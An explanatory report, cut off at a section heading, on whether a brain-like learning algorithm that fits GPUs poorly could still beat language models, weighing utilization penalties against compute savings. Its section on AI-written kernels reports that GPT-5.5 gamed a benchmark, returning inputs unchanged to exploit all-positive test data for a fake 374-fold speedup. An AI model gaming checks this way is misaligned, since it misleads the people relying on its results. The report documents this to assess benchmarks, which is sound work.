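# Whether a far more efficient learning algorithm could win despite poor fit to GPUs

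## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and then improve by practicing on tasks. Companies train and run them mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which do one kind of arithmetic extremely fast and most others far more slowly. Some researchers believe that a different way of learning, perhaps one closer to the brain's, could reach the same abilities with a small fraction of the computation. But such a method might fit GPUs poorly, and get only a tenth to a hundredth as many operations per second from them as language models do. Whether it could still win, and how long the poor fit might delay it, depends on a few quantities that are easy to confuse.

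### Training, FLOP and GPUs

A learning algorithm uses data or experience to change a system's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the system gets better at something. Language models learn by gradient descent. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program measures the error, works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced it, makes all those changes at once, and repeats the process on more text. In a later reinforcement-learning stage, the model attempts problems and the program makes the behavior that led to good results more likely. The whole process, from random parameters to a finished model, is one training run. From here on, "the incumbent" means this whole approach on GPUs, including reinforcement learning, and "a challenger" means any different learning algorithm that would compete with it.

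Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, the GPU that analysts often use as a yardstick, peaks at about 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP/s in the number format most common in training.

GPUs began as chips for drawing images, which requires repeating the same simple calculation for millions of pixels. They therefore have thousands of small arithmetic units working in step, and the versions sold for AI add special circuits for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Those circuits reach their advertised speed only when the tables are large and dense, meaning that nearly every entry is used in the calculation. Most of the arithmetic in a language model has this form, with the chip multiplying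 a table that holds a layer's parameters by another that holds thousands of pieces of text. This fit is partly deliberate. Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that many researchers had seen attention as a way to make training more parallel even before 2017, when the transformer, the network design behind language models, put attention at its center. The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for this pattern, in which a method can owe its success to the chips of its day.

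Utilization is the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that a program turns into useful work, and it is always below 100 percent over a full run. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the incumbent needs 10^25 FLOP to reach some level of capability and trains on 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization. The run takes 29 days. A challenger that needed the same number of FLOP but ran at 1 percent utilization would take more than three years. The challenger's utilization penalty, P, is the incumbent's utilization divided by the challenger's, which is 40 in this example.

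Now suppose the challenger reaches the same capability with a thousandth of the FLOP. Its compute advantage, A, is the incumbent's FLOP divided by the challenger's, here 1,000. Chip time falls by a factor of A divided by P, or 25, so the run takes 28 hours despite the poor fit. A is defined for a particular level of capability and may be larger or smaller at other levels. If the incumbent could never reach a given level, A would have no finite value, and the only remaining question about hardware would be whether anyone could afford the challenger's run.

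### Two kinds of efficiency

An algorithm has high compute efficiency if it needs little computation to reach a given capability, and high sample efficiency if it needs little data or experience. People who call the brain "efficient" may mean either of these or something else. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay that compares the brain with the physical limits of computing, distinguishes both from energy efficiency (operations per joule) and from speed. The brain's low power draw, about 20 watts, is largely due to its cells and wiring, and copying its algorithm onto a GPU would not reproduce that part of the advantage.

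Chess shows that a learner can need far more data than another and still finish training much sooner. In 2026 lecture slides at Stanford, the computer scientist John Hennessy puts a top human player's training at perhaps 10,000 games over years, and a computer's at millions of games in hours or days. A challenger that needed as few games as a human might still do so much computation on each one that it saved no FLOP, so sample efficiency cannot simply stand in for A.

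The challenger that comes up most often is a brain-like algorithm, which works on the same principles as the brain but need not simulate neurons. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which introduces a series of posts by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) "using similar principles of learning and cognition as the human brain". Byrnes has in mind a kind of reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented, in which the system learns a model of its world and uses it to choose and judge its actions. Other challengers might not draw on neuroscience at all.

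### The argument in steps

The case for a challenger that overcomes its poor fit to GPUs runs as follows.

1. The human brain shows that a much more efficient learner is possible.
2. Such a learner may use GPUs badly.
3. A large enough saving in computation outweighs the bad fit.
4. Hardware lock-in therefore cannot hold the learner back for good.

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the fullest defense of the opening step. The human cortex consists of some 100 million repeating units, which Byrnes takes to run a single, more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. Its design has to fit into a small genome. With that one design, humans invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. No one knows how the algorithm works. Byrnes adds that algorithms already differ in how their performance relates to computation. His example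 is a 2020 study of scaling, in which the curves of prediction error against number of parameters differed between transformers and an older type of network.

Byrnes gives two answers to the objection that, with so much money at stake, someone would have found a better algorithm by now. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this sort are rare, but points to late discoveries such as wheels on suitcases. His stronger answer is the cortex, which exists whether or not anyone understands it. The cortex shows that a learner can do what people do with a human lifetime's experience, but how many FLOP the same learning would take on a chip is a separate question. Later sections therefore cover the brain's computation and the link between saving data and saving computation.

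Byrnes's earlier post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) compared his upper estimate for the brain, 10^14 FLOP/s, with the peak speed of a single gaming GPU, which is nearly the same. A commenter objected that the GPU reaches such speeds only in dense matrix multiplication, whereas brain activity is highly sparse, meaning that most connections carry no signal at any moment. This poor fit would mean the two figures are not comparable, even though both are in FLOP/s. How serious the objection is depends on the learning algorithm, which no one has seen, though Byrnes expects the algorithm to run well in parallel and to train in a couple of weeks. The next section explains where a 10- to 100-fold penalty would come from.

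Once A and P have values, the third step is a division, but A, the challenger's advantage, shrinks whenever an improvement in the incumbent's training lowers the number of FLOP it needs. Byrnes guesses at a thousandfold saving over the language-model training of 2022, which would be more than enough for the challenger to succeed if A stayed fixed. Two later sections cover how fast the incumbent is improving and how large an advantage a challenger therefore needs.

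The conclusion is the part of the argument most open to challenge, because "for good" could mean two years or thirty. It also assumes that somebody will find the algorithm. Poor fit slows every experiment, including the small early ones that would show whether an idea is any good, so a challenger with A far above P could go undiscovered for a long time. Three sections address these problems, covering past cases in which hardware fit settled the outcome, the search for new algorithms, and how quickly engineers could build chips for the challenger.

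Existing hardware could also help the challenger once it is found. The installed fleet, meaning all the AI chips already in data centers, keeps growing while the challenger remains unknown. This could create an overhang, a stock of computing power that a newly found algorithm could use at once, so that capability jumps. Byrnes expects there to be enough chips "lying around" to run hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs at human speed almost as soon as the first one exists. If he is right, a longer wait would mean a more abrupt arrival. The last two sections before the conclusion discuss how large the overhang would be for a challenger that uses those chips badly, and then the choice between delay and abruptness.

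### Three meanings of "win"

A challenger wins in the most modest sense if it is cheaper at equal capability. This requires only that A exceed P when both algorithms run on the same chips at the same price. A company that already trains language models would then have a reason to switch, at least for systems of that capability.

A challenger might also win on a small laboratory's budget, meaning that a team with a few hundred GPUs gets a better system from it than from spending the same money on the incumbent's methods. This is a separate condition because A can depend on scale. An algorithm whose savings appeared only in enormous runs would be cheaper at high capability but would lose every comparison a small team could afford, so the team might well drop it. Byrnes expects something similar. He thinks a brain-like algorithm would look unimpressive beside language models for most of its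 development, then need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further work to get from its first striking results to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field.

In the most demanding sense, winning means beating the largest incumbent systems. The A required is then P multiplied by the gap between budgets. If a small laboratory has a thousandth of the chips that went into the largest language model, and P is 40, it needs an A of 40,000 to match that model in the same training time. The owner of the larger fleet would need only 40 if it adopted the same algorithm. The gap may widen. In an August 2026 interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel discussed how those two companies are on track to control most of the world's usable computing power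 within a few years. Byrnes nonetheless expects a win in this sense, and from almost anywhere, because he thinks tens of thousands of actors could train a superintelligence from scratch once the algorithm is known.

### The incumbent in late 2026

Byrnes guesses that language models will level off short of AGI, but he estimates that more than 95 percent of the people who work on AI safety and governance see them as lying on a continuous path to superintelligence. In the December 2025 edition of his annual review, *My AGI safety research*, he granted that the models had not leveled off yet. In the next edition, dated December 4, 2026, Byrnes (2026) still held that the cortex's algorithm is different from theirs and more powerful. The evidence from the year between the two reviews favors the majority. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model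 Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified all 17 million lines of the proof by computer. Patel cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's research and development work by August, up from under 1 percent in February. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Forecasters still differ widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 above 50 percent. Ege Erdil put it at about 20 percent and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

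In 2025 Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted a million-dollar prize, to show that a good idea can go undiscovered for a long time. The hypothesis has since been proved, but his reasoning still holds. His prediction that language models would remain a research aid, in the same class as programming libraries, has held up less well. This matters because systems that do much of an AI company's research could also look for a more efficient learning algorithm. There may be reason to look for one, since Patel, for all his confidence, says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models lack basic learning capabilities and are less productive as a result. *My research agenda and work* takes a position between the camps. It describes language models with added systems for continuous learning as the most likely route to AI capable of taking over,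 but says something like Byrnes's algorithm could overtake them. If systems built on language models did find such an algorithm, it would start out inside the companies with the most GPUs, and the thousandfold gap in budgets would no longer matter.

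## Why a learning algorithm can run 10 to 100 times slower on a GPU

A GPU stores a model's parameters, or weights, in memory beside the processor and must move each weight to the arithmetic units before calculating with it. Recent GPUs do arithmetic far faster than they move weights, so most of the chip sits idle when an algorithm does few calculations with each number it fetches. A learning algorithm that works like a brain may do very few calculations with each one.

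### The roofline rule

Engineers estimate the loss with the roofline rule, which takes its name from the shape of its graph. It depends on a program's arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP the program performs for each byte it moves from memory:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s for dense matrices of 16-bit numbers. Its data sheet lists twice that, 1,979 trillion, but this assumes that half the entries are zero in a fixed pattern. Its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the memory can deliver, is 3.35 trillion. Dividing the dense peak by the bandwidth shows that a program must perform about 295 FLOP per byte to run at full speed. A program that performs a tenth as many FLOP per byte can reach at most a tenth of the peak.

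A learner might have its own private weights and change them after every experience. To use a weight, the chip reads two bytes, multiplies the weight by a signal and adds the result to a running total, which takes two FLOP. If the change resembles a step of gradient descent, it takes roughly four more FLOP per weight, and the chip has to move four more bytes to read the weight again and write back the new value. The total is six FLOP for six bytes, so the intensity is still about 1. The H100 then runs at no more than 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.34 percent of its peak. If the incumbent runs at 40 percent of peak, the penalty P is about 120.

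Forty percent of peak is a generous assumption for the incumbent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it as a minimum target for training, but recent runs often fall short. In *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), Nvidia's engineers reached 320 trillion FLOP/s per H100 with Qwen3-235B, or 32 percent of peak. With DeepSeek-V3 on the newer GB200, they reached 857 trillion per GPU, or 34 percent of the 2,500 trillion that *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives as the chip's dense 16-bit peak. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21 percent for steady pretraining on Nvidia's B300, and 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts. If the incumbent ran at 21 percent, P would fall to about 60.

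Nvidia's current chip, the Rubin GPU, narrows the gap with 16-bit numbers but widens it with smaller ones. According to Nvidia's Vera Rubin data sheet, it performs 4,000 trillion dense 16-bit FLOP/s and its memory delivers 19.2 trillion bytes per second, so full speed takes only 208 FLOP per byte. The private-weight learner reaches 0.48 percent of the peak and runs almost six times as fast as on an H100. The peak rises to 17,500 trillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and 35,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, where full speed takes 911 and 1,823 FLOP per byte. The learner also speeds up because each weight takes up fewer bytes, but it reaches only 0.22 percent of the peak in either format. The gap would be wider still if the incumbent could train with 4-bit numbers while the learner needed 16 bits to record small changes to its weights. At 20 percent of the 4-bit peak, the incumbent would then run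 about 365 times as fast as the learner.

### Shared and private weights

Language models avoid most of this waiting because the training program loads a layer's weights, applies them to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a large batch, and only then changes them. With B tokens in the batch, each two-byte weight is used for 2B FLOP, so the intensity is roughly B FLOP per byte as long as the matrices are much larger than the batch. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook How To Scale Your Model, puts the threshold for full speed on an H100 at 298 tokens. In one of its examples, 128 chips share a batch of two million tokens, which gives each chip about 16,000 tokens, more than fifty times what it needs.

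On an H100, the penalty P relative to an incumbent running at 40 percent of peak throughput is about 118 divided by the number of experiences that share each loading of the weights. A 10- to 100-fold penalty therefore means that only about 12 to 1 experiences share each loading.

| Experiences per loading of the weights | Highest share of H100 peak | P on H100 | Highest share of Rubin peak | P on Rubin |
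|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34% | 118 | 0.48% | 83 |
| 4 | 1.4% | 30 | 1.9% | 21 |
| 12 | 4.1% | 10 | 5.8% | 7 |
| 64 | 22% | 1.8 | 31% | 1.3 |

These figures are for 16-bit numbers. A learning algorithm therefore runs 10 to 100 times slower if it uses each weight only about one to twelve times before having to fetch it again.

Running many such learners side by side does not help. Three hundred learners do 300 times as much arithmetic as one, but each has different weights, so the chip also moves 300 times as many bytes. An exercise in How To Scale Your Model covers this case, using a separate 8-bit matrix for each item in the batch, and finds that the intensity stays at about 2 operations per byte at any batch size. The same limit would apply after training if every copy of a finished system kept learning separately.

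Identical copies of the learner could instead gather experience in parallel, and the program would merge their changes into one set of weights, much as it does when training a language model. Each copy would then benefit from an experience only after the merge. Nobody knows whether a brain-like algorithm would work this way. Two people cannot average their synapses, so there is no example in nature.

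Engineers have measured GPU performance in test-time training, which is close to the private-weight case. Part of the language model consists of "fast weights" that keep changing as it processes text. *Test-Time Training Done Right* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) found that existing versions, which updated these weights every 16 or 64 tokens, often ran below 5 percent of a GPU's peak. The roofline rule predicts roughly the same figure. With 16 tokens per update, the intensity cannot exceed 16, which limits an H100 to 5.4 percent of its peak, and small weight matrices lower the limit further.

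### Sparsity, sequence and timing

A program that imitates the brain's sparse activity can either include the silent connections in its calculations or try to skip them, and GPUs are poorly suited to both.

A GPU's matrix circuits process dense blocks of numbers, including the zeros. Suppose only 1 percent of a network's connections matter at each step, but a program runs the network as a dense one with large batches. The chip may reach 40 percent of its peak, as it would with a language model, but 99 of every 100 operations multiply by zero. Useful work is then 0.4 percent of the peak, and P is 100. A tool that measured only how busy the chip was would show no problem. Engineers also distinguish useful work from total work in language models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* excludes recomputation, in which the chip repeats a calculation to avoid storing its result, from its utilization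 figures.

Wasted work can easily lead to double counting. Counting only the useful operations makes the challenger's compute advantage A 100 times larger than counting all of them. But running the network as a dense one then raises P by the same factor, so the two changes cancel. Anyone who credits the brain with a saving from sparsity also has to show that a GPU program could skip the zeros.

Skipping zeros usually means giving up the GPU's matrix circuits. The H100's general-purpose units peak at 67 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, about 7 percent of the dense 16-bit peak. A learner that doesn't share weights across examples isn't slowed by this, because memory bandwidth already limits it to 3.35 trillion FLOP/s. Scattered reads are a bigger problem, because memory delivers at least 32 bytes at a time and a lone 16-bit weight uses only two of them. If whole neurons are inactive, a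 programmer can avoid much of this waste by storing each neuron's outgoing weights together and reading only those of the active neurons. But sparsity also makes sharing weights across a batch less effective, because different examples activate different neurons. If each example activates a random 1 percent, a batch needs about 30,000 examples before each loaded weight gets the 295 uses needed to keep the matrix circuits busy.

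The dominant approach already uses a form of sparsity that GPUs handle well. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. This suits GPUs because each expert is still a dense matrix that processes many tokens from the batch at once. However, Nvidia's engineers found that matrix multiplication took less than half of DeepSeek-V3's running time, compared with about 70 percent for a large model without experts. They still reached 34 percent utilization on the GB200, which is not far below the usual target.

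Models that recommend videos or products have a less convenient kind of sparsity. They look up a few rows in very large tables and do little arithmetic with each. Companies still train these models on GPUs, despite low utilization. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) reports 1.43 percent utilization for one such model on Nvidia's A800 GPUs and describes low values as common for this type. If the incumbent reached 40 percent, P would be 28.

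Long chains of dependent steps also slow a GPU, because most of its arithmetic units sit idle while each small step waits for the result of the one before. Starting an operation on a GPU takes several microseconds. In five microseconds an H100 could perform about 5 billion FLOP, so a step that contains only 10 million would use 0.2 percent of the peak. Test-time training has this problem in addition to its low intensity. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) explains that a program that updates the weights after every token cannot calculate the updates in parallel, because each update depends on the weights produced by the previous one. Running many independent learners at once would fill the idle time, but learners with private weights would soon exhaust the memory bandwidth.

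Neurons also signal at irregular times, whereas GPU threads run in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction together. When threads in a group need different instructions, some wait while the others run. Nvidia's *Performance Analysis of GPU Accelerated Applications Using the Roofline Model* lists this as one reason a program can run slower than even the roofline allows. Programmers can avoid the problem by updating every neuron at fixed time steps, but then the chip again wastes computation on inactive neurons.

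A network too large for one chip faces a second, stricter roofline. An H100's links to its neighbors carry 900 billion bytes per second, so the chip has to perform about 1,100 FLOP for every byte it exchanges to stay fully busy. In DeepSeek-V3, whose experts are on different GPUs, this traffic could take up to 60 percent of training time before engineers optimized it. A brain-like learner would mostly send signals rather than weights between chips. These messages might be small, but sending small messages frequently also causes delays. If the learner fits on a single GPU, as Byrnes thinks possible, it avoids this traffic entirely.

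These losses can multiply. If a private-weight learner with 1 percent of its connections active were run as a dense network, it would fetch 100 weights for each one it used. Its useful speed would be 0.0034 percent of the H100's peak, which gives a P of about 12,000. The range of 10 to 100 therefore assumes a competently written program.

### How much better software can recover

FlashAttention is the best-known case of a large gain from programming alone. Attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with others, produces a table of scores that grows with the square of the text's length. Ordinary programs wrote this table to main memory and read it back. FlashAttention, introduced by Tri Dao and colleagues in 2022, divides the calculation into tiles small enough to stay in the processor's fast on-chip memory. It still computes exact attention. *Not All Attention Is Equal*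 (2026) puts the speedup at 2 to 3 times.

Later versions have had less to gain. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) improved on the fourth version by an average of 7.3 percent on Nvidia's B200, though their program was slightly slower in one of the four settings they tested. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports a larger gain, reaching up to 2.13 times the 16-bit speed, but the gain comes from 4-bit arithmetic that the newer chips provide. The calculation between the two matrix multiplications then becomes the bottleneck because 4-bit circuits do not speed it up.

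A private-weight learner would benefit much less from this kind of programming. FlashAttention avoids moving intermediate results to and from main memory, which is possible because they don't need to be kept. The learner has to move its weights, and it must keep the changes to them because those are what it has learned. It could avoid main memory only by keeping all its weights on the processor, where an H100 has room for tens of millions of them. Earlier versions of test-time training did this with custom programs, but Zhang, Bi and colleagues point out that this approach generally requires parts of the network to change almost independently of one another.

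Changing the algorithm itself can bring larger gains. The same team updated the fast weights once per chunk of 2,048 to one million tokens instead of every few tokens. Utilization on Nvidia's A100 rose from below 5 percent to as much as 70 percent, at least a 14-fold gain. The new version was competitive with leading alternatives at modeling language. But it treats the tokens within a chunk as an unordered set, so the team had to add ordinary attention over short stretches of text to recover their order. *ParaTTT* (2026) instead calculates the updates in parallel and refines them over several rounds. Going from two rounds to five raised its peak memory use from 164 to 247 GiB per GPU.

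Such changes could reduce a challenger's advantage (A) along with its penalty (P). For example, if the advantage came from learning immediately from each experience, updating in large chunks might lose part of it. In a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, Google DeepMind engineers Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg write that researchers routinely convert problems into chains of matrix multiplications so they can use decades of work on chips and compilers. They add that nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence can be expressed this way.

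### Programs written by AI

Specialists take a long time to write kernels, the low-level programs that run on a GPU, and since 2025 many groups have used language models to write them. The usual test is KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks, and published speedups on it depend heavily on the type of average. *LLM4LLM* (2026) compares such systems and lists one, KernelBlaster, with an arithmetic mean speedup of 10.2 on tasks of middle difficulty but a geometric mean of 2.6, a difference due to a few extreme results.

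Some of those results are not real. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual test compares new kernels with a version of PyTorch, the standard AI software library, that does not use the matrix circuits for 32-bit calculations. The test's inputs were also all positive. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited this in a task that required replacing negative numbers with zero. Its kernel simply returned the input unchanged, and scored a 374-fold speedup. With a fair baseline and more varied inputs, GPT-5.5's average over all tasks fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88, which was still the best of the seven models. In *KernelGenBench* (2026), which covers 210 operations, the working kernels that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in a single attempt were also slower than existing software. They ran at 0.70 times its speed, and at 0.49 times for operations from Nvidia's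 matrix library.

AI could help a challenger more than these numbers indicate. The models date from the first half of 2026, and in both cases they had no chance to time their kernels and revise them. Their kernels were also compared with software that specialists have tuned for years because language models depend on it. A new algorithm would have no such library, so AI would be improving on whatever kernels its inventor had managed to write. However, the algorithm might need unfamiliar operations, with few examples for AI to learn from. *KForge* (2026) also notes that tests of single kernels do not show how much faster a whole model becomes. If one kernel takes half of the running time, even an infinitely fast replacement only doubles the model's speed.

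### The ceiling on optimization

In February 2026 Byrnes argued in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the gains from optimizing a fixed algorithm on a fixed chip always have a ceiling, because utilization cannot exceed 100 percent and a number cannot have fewer than one bit. He guesses that optimization might gain a factor of 20 over a slapdash first version, and perhaps a factor of 3 over one that has already had many months of work.

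FlashAttention's history fits Byrnes's account well, and the roofline rule can be used to calculate his ceiling. For a learner with private 16-bit weights on an H100, it is 0.34 percent of peak throughput. A 20-fold improvement could raise such a learner from 0.017 percent to that ceiling and lower P from about 2,400 to 120, but no kernel could go further, whether a person or an AI wrote it. AI can shorten the time it takes to reach the ceiling, perhaps from years to weeks. The 14-fold gain in test-time training came after people had already written custom kernels, but it doesn't contradict Byrnes's account, because it came from changing the algorithm and he counts such changes separately.

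Software can therefore remove the losses from badly arranged memory and from work on silent neurons, and it can shorten many of the delays between steps. But the chip's memory bandwidth physically limits how fast it can read and write private weights. Suppose a learner's weights fill the H100's 80 GB of memory and every experience involves all of them. Reading the weights once takes 24 milliseconds, and reading them twice and writing them back takes about 72, so the learner can process at most 14 experiences per second. A Rubin GPU, with 288 GB of weights, allows about 22. If each experience involves only 1 percent of the weights and the program reads no others, both rates rise a hundredfold. Storing the weights in fewer bits would also help, though the incumbent can do the same. Any further speedup requires either higher memory bandwidth, which a chip designed for the learner could provide,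 or several experiences sharing one set of weights. Sharing among 64 would bring P below 2 on either chip, so the size of the lasting penalty depends mainly on whether the unknown algorithm can process that many experiences before updating its weights.

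## How much computation the brain uses, and the advantage that implies

A challenger that needed only a thousandth of the incumbent's FLOP would overcome a penalty of 100. The brain is the one known learner that might need so little computation, so most estimates of the compute advantage, A, start there. They multiply the computation a brain does each second by the length of a human upbringing, then compare the result with the FLOP used to train a leading language model. Middling assumptions put A between about 150 and 5,000. Other assumptions that neuroscientists take seriously put it below 1 or in the millions.

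### Counting spikes

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. With his main one, the "mechanistic method", he estimates the FLOP a computer would need to reproduce the signals that brain cells send one another. Neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel to synapses, the junctions with other neurons. Each synapse has a weight, which sets how far an arriving spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron. The core of the estimate is one multiplication:

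FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

The brain has about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10^14 to 10^15 in total. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates took that as the average. Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, mainly because spikes use energy. He cites a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. At Carlsmith's rates, 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second.

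The last factor, the number of FLOP per spike at a synapse, is the least certain. In the simplest model, a spike adds the synapse's weight to the neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith's upper figure is 100 FLOP, which covers the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 FLOP for the way a spike's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds and also allows for details not yet identified. Multiplying the factors gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

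Each neuron also has to combine the inputs from its synapses and either fire or stay silent. Modeling this with a simple threshold, checked every 10 milliseconds, takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron, while the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic model of the currents through a neuron's membrane, take about a million. Across 10^11 neurons, that comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the same range as for synapses. For learning, which changes the synapses' weights, Carlsmith allows from less than 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, and he counts this among his largest uncertainties. He expects slower chemical signals and non-neuronal cells to add little. Since he rounds to powers of ten, the total stays at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and he sees a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

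The range depends heavily on counting computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A program that updated every synapse once a millisecond would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Single neurons may also be more complicated than the simple models of them. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep neural network to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and Carlsmith estimates that the network used about 10 million FLOP per millisecond of activity. Running one such network for every neuron in the brain would take about 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this estimate limited weight because the network may be much larger than necessary.

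Other methods don't narrow the range much. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does about 10^9 calculations per second and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. But when Carlsmith scaled up the computation used by recent neural networks that predict the spikes of retinal cells, he got 10^16 to 10^20.

### Running the algorithm without simulating the neurons

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's formula and takes the low end at nearly every step. He thinks 10^14 synapses is a much better guess than 10^15, because not all neurons have as many synapses as the large cortical ones. He also prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1, because the neurons that fire fastest are small and account for few synapses.

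| | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | about 10^14 |
| Spikes per second at each | 0.1 to 1 | nearer 0.1 than 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 to 100 | 1 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 to 10^17 | 10^13 to 10^14 |

Byrnes then argues that even this is too much, because running an algorithm takes less computation than simulating the parts of a machine that runs it. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplied them would give the same answer but take the laptop orders of magnitude more work. His other example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3-megahertz processor. One programmer struggled to make a perfectly faithful imitation of it run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, though rougher imitations had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

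Carlsmith makes a similar calculation for Nvidia's V100, a GPU with about 2 × 10^10 transistors that tick 10^9 times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip and counted one FLOP per transistor per tick would estimate its capacity at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the real figure of about 10^14 FLOP/s.

For this reason, Byrnes is comfortable cutting the brain's figure by perhaps a factor of 100, though he says he offers no justification for the number. His range for spikes tops out at 10^14 FLOP/s even without this cut, so he calls 10^14 a very conservative upper bound. The cut would lower the range to 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s.

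The examples give good reason to expect some saving, but they do not show how large it is. Chip designers build layers that hide the transistors from the programmer, and nobody knows whether the brain has anything comparable above its synapses. Language models have no such layer, so counting how often a model uses each of its weights gives nearly the right number of FLOP, with no factor of 100 to remove. Forecasters were also less optimistic than Byrnes when he wrote. In early 2023 the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, for a system that he considered much less capable than the one he had in mind.

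### From one second to an upbringing

A billion seconds is about 32 years, long enough to raise and educate an expert. At 10^14 FLOP/s the brain does 10^23 FLOP in that time, and at 10^15 it does 10^24.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI models, is xAI's run for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also gives 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 but marks that figure as speculative. Dividing the smaller run by the higher estimate of the computation in an upbringing gives an A of 150, and dividing the larger run by the lower estimate gives 5,000. The next table keeps Grok 4 as the numerator and varies only the assumption about the brain.

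| Assumption about the brain | FLOP/s | FLOP in a billion seconds | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's range with the further cut of 100 | 10^11 to 10^12 | 10^20 to 10^21 | 500,000 to 5 million |
| Carlsmith's low end | 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 |
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10^14 | 10^23 | 5,000 |
| The amount Carlsmith thinks is probably enough | 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 |
| Carlsmith's high end | 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 |
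| Every synapse updated each millisecond | 10^17 to 10^18 | 10^26 to 10^27 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Every neuron as costly as Beniaguev's network | 10^21 | 10^30 | 0.0005 |

The numerator is less certain than it looks, because companies seldom publish the size of their training runs. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest run of late 2026 would be near 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and every value of A in the table would be ten times higher. But the larger run would also produce a more capable model, so the higher values would not mean that the challenger had a larger advantage. The proper numerator is the size of the smallest run that would give a language model the abilities of one educated person, and no one has measured that.

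The brain's figures also leave out silent synapses. The commenter on Byrnes's post who objected that GPUs are fast only with dense matrices calculated that a dense version would need 10^17 FLOP/s, which lowers A from 5,000 to 5. It would update 10^15 positions 100 times a second, and most of them would be zeros because at least nine in ten of the possible local connections in the cortex are missing. Skipping the zeros keeps A at 5,000, but memory bandwidth then limits the program's speed. The commenter estimated that this program would need about 100 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming GPUs, because each can read only 10^12 of the required 10^14 bytes per second. This hundredfold shortfall is the utilization penalty of a learner with private weights, so an A of 5,000 has to be set against a P of roughly 100.

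### Could one gaming GPU do it?

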